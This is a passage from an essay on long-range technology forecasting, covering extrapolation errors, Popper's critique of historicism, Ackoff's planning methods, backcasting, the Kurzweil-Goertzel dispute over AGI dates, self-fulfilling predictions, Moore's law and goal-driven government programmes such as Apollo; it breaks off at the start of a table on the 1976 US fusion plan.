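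Their central forecast is that solar will supply about 85 trillion kilowatt-hours a year by 2050, roughly as much as all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% range runs from 18 to 290 trillion. Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), includes a version of the same study with almost the same central figure but a range of 13 to 470 trillion. The top of the range is 16 times the bottom in the first version and 36 times in the thesis. Forecasters who measure past errors still have to use judgment to turn them into a range.

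The thesis also finds that standard methods of fitting S-curves tend to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even after 30% of the curve is visible. This may help explain why internet use later rose so far above Modis's ceilings.

### Other studies of extrapolation

Few published extrapolations are tested this way. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues searched for studies from 1990 to 2022 that extended technological trends (*Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, 2023). Their search returned 5,498 items, most of them irrelevant, and they read 327 in full. Only 25 described their methods and data clearly and checked their forecasts against data they had held back.

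These 25 studies used forecasting methods 72 times. Growth curves, including exponentials, S-curves and Wright's law, made up 28 of those uses. Machine learning made up 19, though nine of those were ordinary linear regression. Tsai and colleagues found no method that was generally best. Several studies reported that a new hybrid method had beaten older ones, but usually on only one or two technologies. Tsai and colleagues want more evidence before accepting that hybrids are better.

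Many of the tests also covered short periods. One study fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors up to 2014 and checked it against the next four years. Another fitted three curves to four years of data on the efficiency of light-emitting displays and tested them on the following four. These results help a company plan its next product, but they provide almost no evidence about forecasts for 2060.

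Meng and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Tsai and colleagues, compared forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws with those of experts for six energy technologies. The formulas came closer to the actual costs overall, which fits Kahn's view that experts underrate progress, but the formulas also tended to be too pessimistic. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, long-range predictions leaned slightly optimistic, so a forecaster can't simply correct for one constant bias.

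### What the data leave out

The cost databases contain technologies that someone thought worth tracking for years, and most of these succeeded. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset probably has "a strong sample bias". An invention that never reached the market has no price history, so its failure doesn't widen the error bars estimated from these data.

Farmer and Lafond's selection adds to the problem, because they chose the 53 technologies by looking at each complete record, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. They dropped nuclear power, one of 13 exclusions, because its cost rose over the period. A forecaster in the 1960s might well have expected it to get cheaper, but the 8,212 forecasts don't include that mistake. Their error ranges therefore suit a technology already known to improve, and are probably too narrow for one that only looks promising.

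Cost is also a narrow measure of progress. Nagy and colleagues point out that no single number describes a computer, which has speed, size and storage capacity as well as a price. The product may also change over time. A 1970 television and a 2010 television each count as one unit, and a modern transistor does a different job from an early one. A falling price shows that people can afford more of something, but it doesn't show whether the product can do a new kind of task.

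One-off milestones are harder still, because the method needs many comparable forecasts. A forecaster can sometimes avoid this problem when a milestone belongs to a series. In another study that Tsai and colleagues review, Cho and Anderson used features such as weight and horsepower to predict when armies would introduce new battle tanks. They fitted their model to 27 tanks that appeared up to 1978, and its predicted dates for 11 later tanks were wrong by 3.3 years on average.

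Forecasters may also be able to replace the milestone with a level on a measurable curve. For quantum computers, Sevilla and Riedel (2020) combined the number of basic units in a machine and their error rate into a single index. They extrapolated the index and gave a less than 5% chance that a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, would be built before 2039. Most milestones don't get a forecast with both a date and a probability. The forecast relies on an estimate of how large a machine the task requires, and a better algorithm could lower that requirement without any change in the hardware trend.

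Neither approach works well for predicting when the first machine as intelligent as a person will be built. Forecasters have no series of earlier cases from which to measure an error, and they have not agreed which level on any curve would correspond to such a machine. If a forecaster writes "2045, give or take ten years", both the date and the ten-year margin are matters of opinion.

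## The case for choosing a future and working towards it

A forecaster who extends a curve treats the decisions of engineers, companies and governments as part of the trend. An active forecaster objects that they could decide differently, and that a forecaster may be able to persuade them to. Much of the philosophical support for this objection comes from Karl Popper, who was responding mainly to Marxism.

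### Why a trend is not a law

Popper attacked what he called "historicism", the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that historicists mistake trends for laws, and that technical progress is one of the trends that encourage this mistake.

A law covers every case of some kind, while a trend describes one stretch of history. In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, Popper imagines a thread that can carry only one pound. The law is that any such thread breaks under a heavier weight. To predict that a particular thread will break, we also need a fact about it, for example that somebody has hung two pounds on it. Scientific predictions are therefore typically conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow." Popper calls an unconditional "Y will happen" a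 prophecy.

Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally. Popper explains that the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same motions, so the conditions behind the prediction stay in place. Society isn't like that, and a social trend lasts only as long as its conditions do. For example, the trend Marx saw towards the accumulation of factories and machines would be unlikely to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. Popper advises anyone who relies on a trend to keep imagining conditions under which it would disappear. Armstrong later did much the same with Moore's law.

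Popper also argues that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new discoveries. New knowledge strongly affects the course of history, but people can't predict scientifically what they will discover later, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it.

These arguments rule out certainty, but a forecaster can manage without it. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, argues that every forecast from a trend assumes that conditions will stay the same, and that the longer the forecast, the more likely something is to upset them. He adds that we never know whether we have thought of all the conditions. Farmer and Lafond measured how often past trends in cost went wrong, for whatever reason. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, as Jordan would expect, but the forecasts were still useful ten years ahead. Piirainen and Gonzalez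 (2015), in *Theory of and within foresight*, similarly argue that nobody can validate a claim about the future until the date arrives, but that a forecaster with a sound theory and a model checked against past data may predict "with some confidence".

The argument about knowledge also applies to some forecasts more than others. Someone can predict that computing will get cheaper without knowing which inventions will be responsible. Predicting when somebody will write software as intelligent as a person is much harder, because we don't know which discoveries are missing or how many.

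Popper's views only partly support planners, though. He thought that large-scale planning fails for the same reason as prophecy, because both depend partly on knowledge that nobody has yet. He preferred "piecemeal social engineering", in which people pursue one specific goal at a time so that they can notice harmful side effects and correct them. A programme to build one fusion plant might fit this approach, but a blueprint for the whole economy of 2060 wouldn't.

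### Designing a future instead of preparing for one

The planners' version of the argument comes from Russell Ackoff, a pioneer of operational research, which uses scientific and mathematical methods to improve an organisation's decisions. Ackoff criticised his own profession in *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979). According to Pidd (2001), in *The futures of OR*, he objected to what he called "predict and prepare", the habit of forecasting the likely future and then helping an organisation cope with it. In Pidd's image, the most such an organisation can hope for is to have the right coloured flags to wave when the future arrives.

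Ackoff wanted analysts to "design and invent" instead. His main reason was that successful organisations change their surroundings as well as responding to them. A bank that forecasts how many customers will use its branches, for example, also influences that number by opening and closing branches.

Ackoff (2001), in *A Brief Guide to Interactive Planning and Idealized Design*, sets out a method for choosing a future and working towards it. The planners begin with a projection of what will happen if the organisation changes nothing, and use it to work out how the organisation would eventually destroy itself. They then imagine that it was destroyed last night, and design the replacement they would most like to have today. Finally, they work to close the gap between the projection and the design by choosing the means, finding the money and people, assigning the tasks, and checking the results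 so that they can revise the plan.

Ackoff still extrapolates, but he uses the result as a warning. This is sensible, because a projection of what will happen if nobody acts can be useful even if it doesn't come true, though a strict follower of Popper might think it uses trends too freely.

His method is less useful for long-range technology because the design may not include any technology "not currently known to be feasible", a rule meant to keep it from becoming science fiction. A power company could use the method to redesign itself around solar panels, but not around fusion plants, which nobody yet knows how to build.

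Twenty years after Ackoff's attack, Pidd agreed with him that tangled strategic problems had needed a new approach, and noted that methods similar to what Ackoff wanted had become popular in Britain. But Pidd thought Ackoff had probably been wrong that highly mathematical work would have little strategic use, because airlines and others had come to depend on large optimisation models to set their prices. Pidd heard little about Ackoff's own planning method, at least under its original name.

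French planners had reached a similar position by 1957, when the philosopher Gaston Berger was promoting what he called *la prospective*. *Future memories* (Godet, 2010) traces the idea to another philosopher, Maurice Blondel, who said that the future "is not forecasted, rather it is prepared". Godet started out in 1971 modelling France's long-term energy needs for its Atomic Energy Commission, and soon decided that forecasting was in crisis. He calls it preactive to prepare for a change one expects, and proactive to bring about a change one wants. He thinks that most forecasting and scenario work is only preactive, and that futurists have produced too many scenarios and too few projects.

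Godet's best example is the *Global 2000* report to the US president, which warned that the world would be more crowded and more polluted by 2000 if current trends continued. Its director, Gerald Barney, said in a 1982 interview that somebody had reworked this sentence, and that one version had "policies" where the other had "trends". Both versions rest on the same numbers, but a reader who sees "trends" may conclude that nothing can be done, while "policies" points to the people responsible.

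Godet goes too far when he calls any kind of prediction "an imposture". In the same article he credits Herman Kahn with foreseeing longer lives and better harvests, which Kahn could hardly have done if nobody can predict anything. Godet also says that many people predicted the 2008 financial crash but nobody prevented it, and he asks what use a forecast is if it doesn't change policy. His objection applies more to the people who ignored the forecasts than to forecasting.

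### A relevance tree and a backcast for fusion

Wanting a future doesn't tell anyone what to do on Monday, so planners have developed procedures for getting from a goal to a list of tasks. Suppose that the goal is again a fusion plant that feeds the grid in 2045. (The figures below are invented.)

A relevance tree splits a goal into requirements and each requirement into tasks. At every split, planners divide a weight of 1 among the branches according to how much each contributes. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the relevance of the task at its end.

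| Requirement | Weight | Task | Weight within the requirement | Relevance to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable plasma | 0.3 | Long-running experiments | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| | | Stronger magnets | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Durable walls | 0.4 | Neutron test facility | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| | | New alloys | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Tritium supply | 0.3 | Breeding tests | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| | | Fuel recovery | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The tree helps planners notice that a dull test facility may deserve as much attention as a spectacular plasma experiment. But the weights are judgments, and the arithmetic can make them look like measurements. The weights also don't show the chance of success. Fuel recovery has a relevance of only 0.06, yet the plant can't run without it. If the plant needs all six tasks to succeed, and each has an independent 80% chance, the chance of reaching the goal is 0.8^6, or about 26%.

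Backcasting starts from a fuller description of the desired future. John Robinson introduced the term in 1982 for studies of energy policy, and Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed the method for changes that take 20 to 100 years. His subtitle calls it "a recipe for people who hate to predict". Geurs and van Wee (2004), in *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*, summarise it in seven steps, which would look something like this for the fusion plant:

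1. **Set the objectives.** The planners want to know whether one country could have fusion power by 2045. They decide to compare a public programme with a private one.
2. **Turn them into targets.** The plant must supply 500 megawatts for at least 80% of the year, below a stated price.
3. **Describe the present.** The planners list the existing experiments, the suppliers, the trained engineers and the relevant laws.
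4. **Specify what lies outside their control.** This includes the price of gas, the demand for electricity and interest rates up to 2045.
5. **Build the scenarios.** They describe 2045 and some years in between, and check that the descriptions are consistent. For example, there must be enough tritium to start the plant.
6. **Work out what people would have to do.** Somebody must pay for the test facility, and a regulator must write safety rules.
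7. **Examine the consequences.** If the electricity would cost three times the target price, the planners return to the earlier steps and change the design or the target.

Even people who hate to predict have to make forecasts at step 4. A sensible planner would take them from somebody who measures errors.

Geurs and van Wee point out that Robinson's outline pays too little attention to the order and timing of events between now and the target year. For fusion, order and timing are most of the problem. If the prototype must work by 2037 and takes five years to build, construction has to start in 2032. If its builders need two years of materials tests first, the test facility must open in 2030, and if that takes three years to build, work has to begin in 2027. If the facility takes six years instead, the plan slips to 2048 unless somebody can shorten another step. A backcast can therefore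 show that a goal is already out of reach before anyone spends money on it.

Geurs and van Wee applied the method to Dutch transport. Their target was to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 80% between 1990 and 2030, and other pollutants by even more. They concluded that this would require much faster technical development, strict changes in behaviour and early government action. They also assumed that other wealthy countries and the rest of the economy would make equally deep cuts, which Dutch planners could not arrange.

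Choosing a target isn't enough. The Netherlands already had an official target of keeping road traffic's carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 no higher than in 1986. Emissions from Dutch transport rose by about 30% in the 1990s alone.

Geurs and van Wee, drawing on the Swedish researcher Dreborg, suggest judging backcasting mainly by the ideas it produces rather than by the standards of scientific proof. That is fair for a study meant to widen a government's options, but it means a backcast can't support a claim about when something will happen unless somebody estimates how likely each step is.

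### The quarrel over Kurzweil's passivity

Some of Kurzweil's sharpest critics shared his belief in the Singularity. In June 2002, on a mailing list for people who held that belief, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that Kurzweil was helping the public to understand the Singularity, and presumably hoped to nudge it in a better direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed. He worked at the Singularity Institute, which wanted to influence how the Singularity happened, and in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002) he wrote that Kurzweil believes "in the inevitability of his curves, not in activism".

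Yudkowsky thought this followed from the way Kurzweil argued. Saying that X would improve the chances of a Singularity implies that it might not happen without X, and a speaker trying to convince an audience that the Singularity is inevitable will see that as a weakness in the case. Yudkowsky thought the same reason explained why Kurzweil talked only about copying the brain. A general theory of intelligence might produce AI sooner, but this route is harder to defend on television because nobody can show in advance that people will find such a theory.

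Yudkowsky also described asking Kurzweil why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. Kurzweil answered that such AIs were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky found the answer bizarre and concluded that Kurzweil's "Singularity" was just ordinary technological progress.

Kurzweil's reply fits his law of accelerating returns, which assumes that better tools speed up the development of the next generation of tools. Faster thinkers could keep the curve going. But he would still have to explain why a millionfold increase in thinking speed should produce almost exactly the same growth as human engineers had produced before.

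Yudkowsky's post gives only one side of the dispute, and he had an obvious reason to favor the view that individuals matter. It also doesn't discuss Kurzweil's argument for passivity. If progress comes from millions of small advances by competing companies, one more enthusiast makes hardly any difference to when a technology arrives.

Even if that is right, it doesn't settle the matter, because Yudkowsky wanted people to influence both when the Singularity happens and whether it goes well. A curve of computing power doesn't show whether it will go well. Somebody could accept all of Kurzweil's dates and still think that the most important part of the future is undecided.

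Goertzel later made his own case against Kurzweil's dates. He contrasted Kurzweil's most likely date with how soon a funded, concerted effort could succeed, and named ten years, in a 2006 talk and an essay of 2010. In another talk, Goertzel (2007) gave three figures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with broad, human-like intelligence:

- Around 2040, if researchers first have to learn how the brain works and then imitate it.
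- 2020, through computer science, if there is a concerted effort to fund the field. He noted that there wasn't one at the time.
- Five years, or about 2012, for his own project, Novamente, with enough funding and if "everything went right".

Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Goertzel's of 2020 can both be reasonable, as the two fusion dates could, because only Goertzel assumes a concerted effort. Goertzel also gives an early date by which that effort might succeed, while Kurzweil gives a date he considers likely. The invented figures below show how one person could accept both.

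| Human-level AI by | With a concerted effort | Without one | Overall, if the effort has a 10% chance of happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 25% | 2% | 4% |
| 2029 | 70% | 48% | 50% |

This person would bet on about 2029 and would also tell a rich donor that 2020 was quite possible. They could say both only because the two middle columns differ. Someone who thinks funding hardly matters, as Kurzweil does if Yudkowsky describes him correctly, would fill both columns with nearly the same numbers. So their disagreement is about the size of the gap between the columns, which neither date shows.

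Kurzweil expected brain research to yield software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, while Goertzel expected it to take until about 2040. Both were forecasting how long the same route would take, so at least one of them must be wrong.

### Wishful thinking and feedback

The active approach gives a forecaster reasons to be optimistic in public. People who want money for a project need a date close enough to interest a donor, and years of working towards a goal may also make it seem nearer than it is. Goertzel's dates fit this pattern closely, since he expected five years for his own project, thirteen for his field, and more than thirty for the rival approach.

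Someone who honestly believes computer science is the fastest route will naturally choose to work on it, so the pattern doesn't prove bias. Goertzel may also have known more about Novamente than any outsider. But in 2007 the project had three full-time staff, he estimated that its software was maybe 40% complete, and he was teaching a simulated character to play fetch. An outsider would probably have wanted to know how often software projects at that stage finish on time. Goertzel himself remarked that Microsoft couldn't predict how long the next version of Windows would take.

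Passive forecasters can also be wishful thinkers. Yudkowsky accuses Kurzweil of wanting to believe that the Singularity is both inevitable and good, and Schmidhuber admitted that he would like to live to see his own series of milestones converge. But an active forecaster's hopes can be partly self-fulfilling. *Backcasting* (2026), an article on the American Philosophical Association's blog, notes that a scenario becomes more likely if enough people work towards it. That justifies a higher estimate of the chance that people will make the effort, but not of the chance that the effort will succeed, which depends on whether the technical problems are solvable.

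One remedy is to have somebody with no stake in the project estimate its chance of success with and without the funding. Exaggerating the first estimate or understating the second makes a project look better, and a funder who sees only one date can't detect either.

Roberts published his critical appraisal of both exploratory and normative forecasting in 1969, when the distinction was still new. MIT Press reprinted it in 1978 in a book on system dynamics, a way of simulating how the parts of a system affect one another over time. Both approaches easily leave out feedback, a weakness that system dynamics exposes.

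An exploratory forecast can change what it predicts. If a government reads that fusion will arrive in 2050, it may decide that there is no hurry to build the test facility, which would delay fusion beyond 2050. A plan that works backwards from a goal to the tasks it requires can miss the effect of early results on later budgets. If a programme needs ten years of work at its opening budget, and funders disappointed by early results cut that budget by 5% every year, the work takes about thirteen and a half years. If they cut it by 10% every year, the programme never finishes, because the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... never reaches ten.

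Planners can reply that they don't have to treat a plan as fixed. Ackoff insists that planning should be continuous, with regular checks on whether each decision is having the expected effect. Checking this way deals with the feedback, but the date will then move every time the planners revise the plan, and outsiders will find it harder to judge the original forecast.

### What Goertzel's 2020 date can be faulted for

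No machine in 2020 had the broad intelligence that Goertzel meant. That would prove an unconditional prediction wrong, but his date depended on a concerted effort to fund the field, and he can reply that the effort never happened or came too late.

Goertzel's forecast has the conditional form that Popper recommends, but it lacks the features that make such predictions testable. A physicist can hang two pounds on as many threads as necessary, and has a general law that predicts what each thread will do. Goertzel had no law connecting money to machine intelligence, and funding AI research from 2007 onwards could be tried only once.

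It is also unclear whether the condition was met. By 2020 DeepMind and OpenAI both had general AI as their stated aim, and both had far more money than Novamente. A critic could call that a concerted effort, while a defender could argue that most of the money arrived too late to test a date of 2020. The dispute can't be settled because Goertzel didn't specify a sum or a starting year. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, and he could have avoided it in 2007 by adding a sentence that gave both.

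His wording is also a problem, because an outcome that "could quite possibly" happen can fail to happen without proving him wrong. The five-year figure for Novamente is even harder to prove wrong, because it applied only if everything went right, and any failure would show that something hadn't. He also said he had no time to explain why he chose 2020, so his listeners couldn't check his reasoning. A statement such as "with $100 million a year from 2008, there is a 30% chance by 2020, and without it 3%" would have been much better. One such forecast still proves little, but someone who collected fifty could check whether about 30% of the funded projects succeeded.

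Goertzel deserves some credit for saying that computer scientists wouldn't have to wait for neuroscientists to map the brain. Today's leading AI systems didn't depend on such a map. However, they learned mostly from enormous collections of human writing, whereas he had planned to raise an artificial baby in a simulated world. He was right about which field would get there faster but doesn't seem to have known how, which is roughly what Popper would have expected.

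The ten-year forecast has a different problem, which is that it never expires if the ten years begin only when the money arrives. Its author can repeat it for decades. Readers can still check it, because a field that is making progress should need less time as the years pass. Someone who says "ten years, if you fund us" in one decade and again in the next implies that the work in between brought the goal no closer.

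## How far forecasts and programmes change the date

Goertzel thought that a concerted effort could bring machine intelligence forward by many years. Kurzweil, if Yudkowsky describes him correctly, thought such an effort would make hardly any difference. To judge between them, it helps to know how far people have moved the dates of other technologies by funding programmes with deadlines, or sometimes just by acting on a forecast.

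### Forecasts that change the outcome

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He imagines a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors, they queue to withdraw their savings, and within two days it can't pay them. He contrasts the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit doesn't depend on what astronomers predict. He also mentions the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people react to it. For example, a traffic service that predicts an empty road may send enough drivers there to fill it.

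When a technology arrives on the predicted date, the forecaster may have understood it well, or engineers may have worked to the forecast. This makes a forecaster's record harder to judge. Merton warns that the prophet will cite what happened as proof of having been right all along.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that people's reactions to published forecasts make economic forecasting impossible. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that a published forecast can still be correct after people react to it, and Herbert Simon reached the same result that year for election forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof. It uses a square with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, on the same scale, so that correct forecasts lie on the diagonal.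 The line showing the outcome of each forecast has to start at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and finish at the right edge, on or below it. If the line has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point will be correct even after everyone has reacted.

A straight-line version shows how this might work for computer chips. Suppose that chipmakers, left alone, would double the number of transistors on a chip every 30 months, and that they move halfway from there towards any figure a forecaster publishes. Then

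outcome = 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × forecast = 15 + 0.5 × forecast.

A forecaster who announces 24 months gets 27. (*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses the same kind of average for probabilities.) More generally,

outcome = a + b × forecast,

where b measures how strongly people react. Unless b is 1, the only correct forecast is a/(1 − b).

| How firms react | a | b | Outcome if the forecast is 24 months | Correct forecast |
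|---|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| They move halfway towards it | 15 | 0.5 | 27 | 30 |
| They always meet it exactly | 0 | 1 | 24 | Any number |
| They always finish three months late | 3 | 1 | 27 | None |
| They relax when it promises fast progress | 45 | −0.5 | 33 | 30 |

The proof fails if firms always finish three months late, because their line then runs parallel to the diagonal and never meets it. Grunberg and Modigliani exclude this case by assuming that outcomes stay within fixed limits.

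When firms move halfway toward a forecast, the only correct forecast is 30 months, the time the industry would have taken anyway. If someone announces 24 months, the industry takes 27, so the forecast is wrong by three months but has also sped up the industry by three months. A forecaster can be both accurate and influential only when firms meet any target they hear, and then the forecast contains no information about chips.

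Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of making good predictions: learning what will happen and steering people towards the predicted outcome. An active forecaster steers openly, but a passive forecaster with a large audience may also steer without meaning to, and this is hard to detect from the record. When the target is 24 months and the work takes 27, firms may have moved halfway towards the target, or they may always finish three months late, so one forecast and one outcome can't show how large b is.

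### When no correct forecast exists

*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think real people rarely react as smoothly as the proof requires. Suppose, for example, that a government will launch a crash programme only if experts predict that fusion power will arrive after 2050. Fusion would arrive in 2040 with the programme and in 2060 without it. The experts can't publish a correct date, because fusion will arrive in 2060 if they predict 2050 or earlier, and in 2040 if they predict anything later.

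*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can overcome even this by choosing partly at random and learning from many trials. The fusion experts could toss a slightly weighted coin and announce either 2050 or 2051. Their average forecast would then equal the average outcome, though each announcement would be wrong by about ten years. Perdomo criticises his own result on similar grounds, because forecasts can pass every test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Fusion forecasters also can't learn from many trials, because fusion will arrive only once.

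The forecaster also has to know how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes how much they will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that in a more general model of an economy, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

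Palacio-Vera also distinguishes between "hermits" and "trackers". Hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while trackers do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. In a group of trackers, a forecast that everyone believes can come true even if nobody could have predicted the outcome privately. Chipmakers are probably closer to trackers, because a firm that expects its rivals to have a better chip in two years needs one too.

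### Moore's law as a target

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie complained in the 1990s that economists treated Moore's law as a natural trajectory and that hardly anybody had studied its causes. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, found that the law was accurate both because the industry came to follow the forecast and because Gordon Moore had changed it to fit what the industry was doing.

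In 1965 Moore drew a line through five points and predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He was about right. In 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980. As a founder of Intel, he knew that a new kind of memory chip in development would leave designers little room for improvement. That chip failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, so the slowdown came almost at once and actual chips fell below his curve. By the late 1970s the doubling time was close to two years, and in Mollick's data on memory chips from then until the mid-1990s it was 26 months.

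Moore later said of his 1975 forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." If he is right, b was close to zero for at least the first ten years, and self-fulfilment can't explain that part of the trend.

Mollick thinks competition from Japan then set the pace. From 1976 to 1979 Japan's trade ministry and the country's five main electronics companies ran a research programme called VLSI, after the very large-scale circuits it was meant to produce. The government paid a quarter of a billion dollars, about 40% of the cost. American firms tried to get ahead by using experimental techniques in their next memory chip, which held 64 kilobits, and ran into delays. The Japanese firms improved their previous design and reached the market almost two years earlier. Memory chips became much cheaper to make as output grew, so latecomers had high costs just as prices were collapsing.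 Two American companies caught up by redesigning their chips at enormous expense.

Mollick argues that before Japanese competitors arrived, everyone's chips would have come out later and the curve would have bent. That suggests competition brought this generation forward by up to two years, and that the forecast mattered less than the fear of being late. Moore eventually called the law self-fulfilling in one respect, telling Scientific American, "People know they have to stay on that curve to remain competitive."

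In the 1990s the US Semiconductor Industry Association published a roadmap, which later became international, with targets for feature size, memory and much else up to fifteen years ahead. Chipmakers buy lenses, light sources, chemicals and test equipment from separate suppliers, and a supplier that is ready two years before the others has no market for its product. A shared date helps suppliers avoid this, even if the date is rather arbitrary.

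Firms then raced to beat the dates. The 1994 edition scheduled chips with 180-nanometre features for 2001 and 130-nanometre features for 2004. Manufacturers had them by 1999 and 2001, and the forecast may have been wrong partly because they had read it.

The targets had much less effect once chips reached a physical limit. The 2001 edition forecast that the fastest circuits on a processor would run at about 11.5 gigahertz by 2010 and almost 29 by 2016. Intel reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 and cancelled its plans for a 4-gigahertz version. Most desktop processors sold in 2016 still ran at between 3 and 5 gigahertz. Until the early 2000s, engineers had lowered the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors, which kept the heat from each square millimetre roughly constant. After that, they couldn't lower the voltage much further without current leaking through transistors that were switched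 off. The industry had the same incentives and the same kind of published target as before, but nobody could build a chip that ran at 11 gigahertz without overheating. Firms instead raised performance by putting several processors on each chip.

Physical obstacles can also delay a target without making it unreachable. In the late 1990s, chipmakers hoped to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light by the mid-2000s. Large-scale production began only around 2019 because the light is so hard to produce and focus.

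Wally Rhines, a long-serving chip industry executive, doubts that targets mattered much. Bits&Chips reports his view that costs fall along a learning curve however engineers achieve it, and concludes that Soviet engineers cut off from the West would also have made computing exponentially cheaper. Solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing support this, because their costs fell steeply without a target as famous as Moore's law. But the article grants that the pace might depend on the society, and any predicted date depends on the pace.

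IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* takes a middle position, that materials limit how fast engineers can shrink circuits but consumer demand and public pronouncements also affect the pace. This seems about right. Nobody can measure b properly, because that would require comparing two copies of the same industry given different forecasts. The evidence suggests that b was near zero before 1975, quite large in the 1990s and near zero again for clock speeds after 2004.

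### Predictions made to raise money

A forecast can also affect the future by persuading people to fund the technology it predicts. Gordon Bell, a computer designer, had led research at Digital Equipment Corporation and run the computing directorate of the US National Science Foundation. In *The Folly of Prediction*, a talk from the late 1990s, he says that companies entering a new market pay consultants to predict that the market will exist, then use the prediction to raise the venture capital that might create it, which sometimes works. Scientists seek government money in a similar way, by promising a better bomb or a trip to Jupiter if they get a computer a thousand times faster. Bell suspects that some people take on grand challenges mainly to keep their funding.

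In 1996 Bell himself bet a friend that videophones would be in wide use by 2001. He expected to lose, so the bet was not his actual forecast. He made it because it would encourage him to work on videophones.

Bell also estimated how far extra spending could speed up the fastest supercomputers. The US Department of Energy wanted a machine that could perform 10^15 calculations per second, a petaflop, by 2010. This required a thousandfold improvement in about thirteen years. Bell expected a factor of 100 from Moore's law, 2 from spending $500 million on one machine instead of $100 million, 3 from combining the budgets of three laboratories and perhaps 3 from competition. These multiply to 1,800, so he thought the goal was possible in theory.

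His factors can be converted into time. A hundredfold improvement in thirteen years is one doubling about every two years. If five times as much money doubles the speed of the machine, it therefore brings the date forward by only about two years. In general,

years gained = doubling time × log₂(improvement that the money buys).

The same doubling of performance would save seven years in a technology that improves by 10% a year. So a programme changes the date less when the underlying trend is steep, which counts in Kurzweil's favour for computing hardware.

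The department got its petaflop in 2008, two years early, from a machine that cost little more than $100 million. Bell's extra money was unnecessary because the designers lowered the cost by adding a processor derived from the one in a games console.

### Programmes with a goal and a deadline

The table lists seven government programmes that set out to produce a technology, or at least a large improvement, within some years.

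| Programme | Goal and date | Public money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (1942) | An atomic bomb, probably in the first half of 1945 | About $400 million planned, $2 billion spent | First test in July 1945 |
| Apollo (1961) | A person on the Moon by the end of 1969 | About $20 billion expected, $25 billion spent | Landing in July 1969 |
| US war on cancer (1971) | No official date, though supporters hoped for a cure by 1976 | About $1.6 billion for the first three years | The death rate rose until 1991 |
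| US fusion plan (1976) | A demonstration power plant between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget | Less than any of those dates required | No plant |
| Japan's VLSI programme (1976) | To catch up with American chipmakers in four years | $250 million | Three-quarters of the world memory market by 1983 |
| Japan's Fifth Generation (1982) | Computers that reason and understand language, in ten years | About $400 million | Working prototypes that few people used |
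| SunShot (2011) | Power from large US solar plants at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour by 2020 | Roughly $250 million a year | Reached in 2017 |

Even when a programme meets its deadline, we have to guess what would have happened without it to judge whether it changed the date. Those guesses differ a lot between these cases.

Apollo probably changed its date the most. The Technium describes a trend curve that put the first satellite and the first Moon landing close to their actual dates, when even optimists such as Arthur C. Clarke expected the landing about thirty years later. Kelly wonders whether the curve was self-fulfilling or had revealed something deep about technology. Later events suggest that the programme itself set the date. NASA's share of the US budget peaked at over 4% in 1966 and was below 1% by the mid-1970s, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. A deep trend should have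 survived the cuts. The Soviet Union was the only other country trying, and its Moon rocket failed on all four test flights. Without Kennedy's decision, the first landing might well not have happened yet.

The Manhattan Project moved the date of the atomic bomb by less, because others were already interested. German chemists had discovered fission in 1938, and British scientists had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from spies, and Britain did in 1952. Without the American project, the first bomb would probably have come sometime in the 1950s, so five to fifteen years seems a fair guess for how much sooner the project produced it.

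SunShot reached its goal for large solar plants three years early but may have had the smallest effect. Those plants became cheap mainly because panels did, mostly as a result of Chinese manufacturing and subsidies in Germany and elsewhere. The programme had more influence over American installation and sales costs, which make up much of the price of household systems, but it missed its goal of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour for those systems by 2020. If the programme had been the main cause of the falling prices, we would expect it to have done better on household systems than on large plants.

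### The 1976 fusion plan

The US fusion plan comes closest to what an active forecaster ought to publish. Written at the government's energy research agency, it sets out five levels of spending and estimates when each would lead to a demonstration power plant.

| Level of effort | Demonstration plant |
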